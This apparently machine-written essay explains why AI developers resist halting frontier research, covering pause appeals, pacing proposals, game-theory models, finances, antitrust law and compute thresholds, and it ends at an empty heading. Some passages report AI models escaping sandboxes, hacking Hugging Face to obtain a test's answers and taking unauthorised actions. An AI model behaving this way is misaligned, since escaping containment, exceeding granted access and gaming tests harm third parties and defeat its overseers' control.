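# Why It Is Hard to Get AI Developers to Halt Research

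## What are AI developers being asked to stop?

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of several large AI companies have called for work on frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, to stop or slow down. At the end of 2026, the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No leading developer has accepted a general halt, and progress has sped up since the first appeal. The appeals differ more than news coverage suggests. Some would close down a whole field of research, while others would forbid nothing.

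### How a frontier model is made

To train a model, a developer needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute is calculating capacity, in practice many thousands of specialised chips running in data centres for weeks or months. The data is mostly text, code and images. The algorithms are the model's design and the method for training it. During a training run, the chips run the model on a stretch of text, measure the error in its prediction of the next word, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make its predictions slightly more accurate. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use software.

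A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without repeating the work that produced it. Most frontier developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file, and they cannot recall the copies. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a common estimate that open-weight models trail the most capable closed models by three to six months.

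Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like the figure because a developer can calculate it before the run starts. But it measures only compute, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, a trend called algorithmic progress. If a new method halves the requirement, a developer can match the model in the example with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a legal limit of 5 × 10²⁴ that the original run would have exceeded.

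Much of the research that produces better recipes happens outside the big run. Staff try ideas on small models and keep what works. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, which leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People use the phrase loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserved it for a system that designs and builds its successor entirely on its own, and said that nobody had reached that point. Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied it to the partial version, which he said was starting to happen across the industry.

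### Halting, capping and pacing

A full halt would stop all work that makes the most capable models more capable. That includes giant training runs, small experiments, later training stages and the search for better methods. People could keep using existing models. A pause is a temporary halt.

A ban on the largest training runs is much narrower. Developers could still look for better algorithms and refine existing models, as long as no single run exceeded the limit. Capabilities would keep rising, though probably more slowly.

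Pacing means slowing the growth of models' capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align each model (make it behave as its developers intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Each request would have to be enforced differently. Enforcing a halt requires knowing what researchers are working on, while enforcing a cap on training runs requires knowing what large data centres are doing. Pacing requires agreement on how fast is too fast and who measures it.

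### The outside appeals of 2023 and 2025

The first appeal to reach a wide public concerned only the largest training runs. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had been released about a week earlier. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. It said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, audits, liability rules and a system for tracking large pools of compute.

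The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused and no government stepped in. The letter did not define "more powerful" in FLOP or by any other measure, so a company willing to pause would have had to decide for itself which of its training runs counted.

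In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a global ban, unlike the temporary pause requested in 2023. The call did not extend to all AI. The institute cited dangers from job losses to human extinction, but said in the same announcement that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

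The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatories within weeks, including five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time. The total later passed 134,000. The request is hard to place between a cap and a halt. Nobody can identify in advance the training run that will produce superintelligence, so a prohibition would probably have to cover the research leading up to it. That would be close to a halt on capability work, whatever its supporters intended for less capable systems.

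### Why insiders changed their minds in 2026

Until June 2026, most of the pressure to halt research had come from outside the leading companies. That month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published figures on how far it had automated its own research. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic conceded that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

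Anthropic runs a fixed test on every new model, which gives a cleaner comparison. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Although the models had become extremely fast at carrying out experiments, they had improved less at deciding which ones to run and were still mediocre at it. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 points where its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and the best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. At a separate set of points, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and another Claude model was the judge in the last test, but the company reported unflattering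 results as well as flattering ones.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but they did not ask developers to use it. Anthropic expected to do so only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did too. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that the company had advocated a pause if laboratories in several countries joined. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* came closer, describing the position as a call for companies to be ready to slow down.

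Then, in July, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, reached the open internet and, without being told to, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them, and that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the hack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. OpenAI first treated the episode as a security failure, but later attributed it to misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. The damage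 was small, but people inside the industry were alarmed by the thought of the same behaviour in a much stronger system, at a time when AI was beginning to speed up the development of stronger systems.

### From a statement to an essay

On 28 July, within days of that news, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 eventually signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google and Meta. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for coordinating a slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

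The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, but many readers missed this. ABC7 San Francisco ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some did want more than the text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

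In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought the statement was deliberately narrow, so that people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come or holding any particular view of the dangers. He also reproduced a tally in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the employee totals came from LinkedIn, but they suggest that support was stronger among senior scientists than across the workforce. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

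By September some insiders were asking for an actual slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", and his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

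His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal problems and needs government support.
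3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Rivals responded the same weekend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff the company was considering slowing development, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had posted "Dario is right". OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. All three men endorsed a slower pace, but none offered to stop.

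### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei wrote that pausing in 2023, as campaigners wanted, "made little sense" because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures, and he believes an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the danger.

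This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but weaker against the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to set up auditors, regulators and a way to track compute. None of that had to wait for better models. Three years later, more than 1,200 insiders, including Amodei, complained that the world lacked the governance tools to slow down.

Amodei still opposes a full halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. His position is hard to reconcile with his company's June paper, in which Anthropic expected to join a verified pause among all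 the leading developers. Perhaps he meant a pause under present conditions, with no way to check on rivals. He instead proposed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Critics find the position convenient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that while Anthropic's chief executive was saying he wanted to slow the race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, shares much more of Amodei's alarm but still describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence in the hope of pulling its competitors towards better safety practices. Insincerity might explain why one executive keeps going while saying that progress is too fast, but it is a poor explanation for Pachocki, or for the hundreds of employees who signed a public warning about their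 own work and went back to it.

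## Why does no company stop on its own?

An engineer can believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still see little point in stopping alone, because rivals would carry on. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, model this predicament as the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the model to the AI laboratories in July 2026, when the employees' letter appeared. The comparison holds only under some assumptions about money and risk. If those change a little, the same companies could reasonably slow down together.

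### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows each company's score for each outcome, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does one point better by racing in either case, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by both slowing. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would slow.

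If the score for racing alone drops from 4 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, a company that expects its rival to slow now prefers to slow too, since 3 beats 2. A company that expects its rival to race still races, since 1 beats 0. Mutual slowing is now stable, but mutual racing still is too, so the result depends on what each company expects of the other. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above one half. In the original game, racing was worth 1 + 3*p*, which is one point more than slowing for any value of *p*.

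The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow. Suppose A has four rivals, and a single company racing would spoil the outcome for all those that slow. If each rival is 80% likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is below the required half, so A would race even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

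The score for racing alone therefore matters a great deal. If it were 2.5 instead of 2, company A would need to be more than 67% sure that a single rival would stop, and at 3 no amount of trust would be enough. Setting the score means judging how much a lead is worth and how much of the risk from racing the company expects to bear itself.

A lead of a few months is worth a fortune if it lets a company automate its research and stay ahead permanently, but much less if competitors soon catch up. A company also normally bears only part of the harm it causes. If its system wrecks other people's computers, the shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and strangers bear the rest. Human extinction would kill the executives too, but they may think it unlikely, or unlikely as long as they are in charge. Amodei writes that the right choices by developers can make the risks "very small", though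 Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A manager who believes it will see little danger in his own company's racing and much more in being overtaken by a careless competitor. If managers at competing companies all think this way, their fear of AI makes them race harder.

Real companies also choose again every few months, which ought to make a truce easier to keep. Suppose the two companies play the first game repeatedly, and each slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that breaks the truce gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). Keeping the truce is worthwhile as long as the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the rival has to notice the breach, and the later rounds have to matter. A company that expects AI to start building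 its own successors may think that one good round will settle the contest, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in its charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Keeping the promise would end the race between the two projects when racing is most dangerous, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it is still competing.

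### What the companies stand to lose

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of the company, so most of that value belongs to shareholders from before the offering. OpenAI had postponed its own offering in September. Both companies have been trying to establish themselves as market leaders before listing, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article first published by The Conversation.

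The exposure goes well beyond the two companies. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was tied to the same shares. The 40% figure is loose, because it includes firms that sell chips, cloud computing and much else besides AI. Still, politicians know that a sudden halt would hurt many people who have never worked in the industry.

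Managers are under pressure from shareholders, who have paid for future profits. A $1.75 trillion valuation makes sense only if Anthropic stays at or near the frontier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit, so investors would have trouble suing it for being too careful, but they can still sell their shares. Its prospectus warned them that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

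Lenders have less reason to be patient than shareholders, because a company owes interest even if it halts research for safety reasons. Its chips also lose value whether or not they are running. If a company paid $10 billion for chips it expects to use for five years, they lose about $230 million in value every six weeks.

Staff hold shares too, and competitors want to hire them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta lured one researcher from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. A company that stopped frontier work would be asking its staff to accept a fall in the value of their shares and turn down offers from firms that had carried on. Many of them also care about safety, as the July letter showed, and some would stay for that reason.

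Customers can leave fastest of all. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and little more than two weeks later it accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of a Reuters report, cites these figures from Ramp, which manages business expenses. They cover single models, so they understate both companies' total sales, but they show how quickly a new model can win business. Some investors told Reuters that they were reassessing Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses.

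A week after Amodei called for a slower pace, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering launching a new model before its IPO to counter Astra's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One source said the company was assessing the model's safety at the same time. People familiar with the company's thinking said it was also debating how to divide its money between new models and better profits, because rising interest rates had made investors more eager to know when profits would arrive.

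That last debate suggests that financial incentives don't always favor speed. A company that halted training could use its chips to serve paying customers and save the cost of the next run, so its profits might well rise for a while. But once a competitor released something better, customers might leave within weeks, judging by how quickly they took to Astra. A halt could therefore be quite good for profits if it bound every leading company, but a company that halted alone would soon lose its business.

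### What Anthropic gave up, and what it kept

Companies have interrupted their training, usually after something went wrong. OpenAI paused training after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, and again in late September when its agents escaped another sandbox. Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had slowed some of its work after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

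Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, wondered whether it was a success for the letter and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The incidents seem the more likely cause. A developer whose model has just broken into someone else's system can no longer treat the risk as other people's, and it has practical reasons to fix its sandboxes before going on. In the game, an incident lowers the score for racing, at least until the repairs are done.

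Anthropic did act without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build its models, to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that screens requests for misuse, and that the pause had delayed some launches.

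The other measure concerns recursive self-improvement. Once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants Congress to pass a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with, which a qualified agency could lengthen considerably. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the initial wait he proposed for the whole industry.

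Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's internal data and reported a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve did in 2025. But the delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic can keep refining its existing models and looking for better methods, though with fewer of its best people.

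Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened that Monday and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise isn't good evidence that investors rewarded caution, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and news of a technical lead would raise the price by itself. Investors may also have already known about the delay. The prospectus had disclosed that Anthropic had held back pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, and this was probably the same model. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay, though they might react differently to an indefinite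 halt.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risk of human extinction from AI, found the offer of 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress would stop during the waits. The rule would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and he considered both assumptions generous.

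The second assumption is too generous, because researchers don't stop work during the wait. They carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this by adding the wait to a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Such simulations rest on guesses about how much AI speeds up research, so the exact figures mean little. But both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing, and any plausible change to the model seems unlikely to close that gap.

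Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, yet Anthropic would not adopt even the 60 to 90 days without a guarantee that OpenAI and others would do the same. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that critics of the laboratories debated for much of November. The writer Scott Alexander argued against it, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it in reply.

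In effect, Häggström thinks that the companies have scored the game wrongly. If racing probably ends in everyone's death, a company doesn't really gain a point by joining the race, and stopping alone at least removes one racer. Stopping might also change what others expect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes this argument about governments in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious. Making the first sacrifice in this way can be sensible in the second version of the game, where trust decides the outcome, but in the first version it only gives the rival 4 points.

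Amodei argues for staying in the race because of what he calls the "Race to the Top". A company at the frontier adopts a responsible practice and uses it to attract staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in it. He admits a tension, because the strategy works best for the leader and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

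The Race to the Top argument has some merit. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, Altman promised the same within the weekend. But evaluators barely slow a company down, and speed is the issue. Practices spread this way when they help win staff or customers, and probably few customers would choose an older model because its maker had stopped improving it. Recent announcements are not encouraging either. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its waiting period, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The Race to the Top may well make companies more careful, but it gives none of them a reason to stop, since a company that stopped would lose the influence the strategy relies on.

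### When slowing down together breaks the law

US antitrust law makes it difficult for companies that won't stop alone to agree to stop together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to produce less or to improve products more slowly is close to what the law was meant to prevent. Each company is still free to stop by itself, but doing so would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Even conversations that might build trust between the companies carry legal risk.

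Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought an industry needed an exemption should ask Congress.

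The AI companies soon ran into this problem. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say that the companies made their deal largely in public, when Amodei proposed a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. They argue that subscribers would get less for their money if AI improved more slowly than it would under competition.

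The antitrust claim depends on whether a public essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. Competitors who only imitate one another break no law, and nobody in that exchange promised to delay a particular model or hold to a particular speed. An effective slowdown would need a signed pact with dates and limits, which would be much easier to challenge in court. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape control and kill everyone, but he objects to leaving safety to private deals between the most powerful companies in the business.

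Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in the September essay, asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI could begin the work without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Both positions can be right, because a company can admit evaluators, publish test results or delay its own model without asking anyone, but it needs legal cover to propose to a rival that both delay.

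Felstead, a lawyer who wrote about the problem ten months before the lawsuit, argues that fear of antitrust action can discourage useful cooperation even if the fear is unfounded. His examples include joint safety tests, reports of near-misses, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses certain safety thresholds. He proposes guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 is a partial precedent, since it limits the damages that research joint ventures can face if they notify the government. But Congress wrote it to help competitors do more research together, so an agreement to pause development would not fit it well.

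The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted other antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption that let four companies coordinate on safety could also let them coordinate on prices. But guidance can only clarify when the government will sue. It cannot stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Only Congress can do that, either by granting an exemption or by imposing the slowdown itself, so that the companies don't need an agreement. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. After its August incidents it asked for a mechanism of coordinated pacing that would be "lawful, verifiable, effective", and by November Amodei was drafting principles for a statute.

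### Would a slowdown suit the leaders?

Some observers think the leading companies want a slowdown because they would profit from it. An article from The Conversation that EconoTimes republished in September describes several possible motives. Voluntary restraint might head off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A slowdown could also give the companies time to earn back some of the enormous sums they have spent on their existing models. And if progress were about to stall for lack of new data or data centres, the companies could save face by calling it a safety pause.

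The last of these can be set aside, since METR found Anthropic's progress speeding up in the autumn.

The others are harder to dismiss. Amodei's plan keeps American controls on chip exports, which hold back Chinese companies and protect Anthropic's lead, whatever else they do. Testing and audits burden a small developer more than one that has just raised $81 billion. A law based on the leading company's suggestions is also likely to be gentler than one written by Sanders. Executives can support such rules in good faith, though they may find it easier to believe in rules that suit them.

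However, the leaders are also asking for some things that would put them at a disadvantage. The waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would delay the leading company while its rivals could catch up. A company mainly interested in protecting its lead would be unlikely to design such a rule. Anthropic also gave up six weeks of pretraining and moved more than 100 people off work that improves its products, without any promise that others would follow. These are real sacrifices, but they are small compared with the value of the company, and a sceptic could say it made them to gain a good reputation in Washington.

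The people who know the industry best are also divided. On the day of the share offering, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. These critics think the company is hardly slowing down, while the subscribers in California are suing it for slowing down too much.

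## Where would the line between permitted and forbidden AI research run?

A law that bound every company would remove the fear of being overtaken, but lawmakers would have to define what it forbids. Soon after the 2023 call for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asked how such a ban would measure size and who would do it. It also asked whether the ban would cover related work that lets developers build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

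Legislators and researchers have proposed several lines. Some depend on the size of a training run or the number of chips, and others on what the finished model can do, what the research is for, or how much of the research AI does by itself.

### The size of a training run

Two laws in force use compute thresholds, though neither forbids any training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the label, and the European Commission can apply it to smaller models or change the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual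 revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its thresholds are far lower than those in current law.

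| Rule | Threshold | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Incident reports; safety framework from large developers |
| Draft treaty, any training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft treaty, any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
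| Draft treaty, chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

Nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, so the drafters set the ban slightly below the size of runs whose models seemed safe in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The monitoring threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The separate limit on further training covers the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty could not stop people using them, but it might stop people making large changes to them.

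A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The inspectors would need to watch for series of runs as well as single ones, because the draft's limits apply to each run. Ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each would total nine times the limit, though each round would stay under it.

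A compute threshold covers the very large pretraining runs behind every frontier model. It also covers large models built for narrow purposes, so the draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### The number of chips

Limiting hardware makes a limit on training harder to break. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs often get less than half the advertised speed, so a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster might take five years.

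Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Home computers would therefore be far below the limit, but some academics' clusters would not. Three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would count as a covered cluster, whatever their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues defined clusters by capacity because, they write, "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. The definition could also cover military and intelligence data centres that do no AI work.

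Someone could try to evade the limit by spreading a training run over many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or share fast connections, and it restricts research into methods for training across distant sites.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much cruder line, based on the type of facility. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214*, it applies to sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of them. Inspectors can easily check whether someone is building such a site. But the bill would leave existing data centres running, so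 the leading companies could continue their research on the chips they have.

### How much compute does a new method need?

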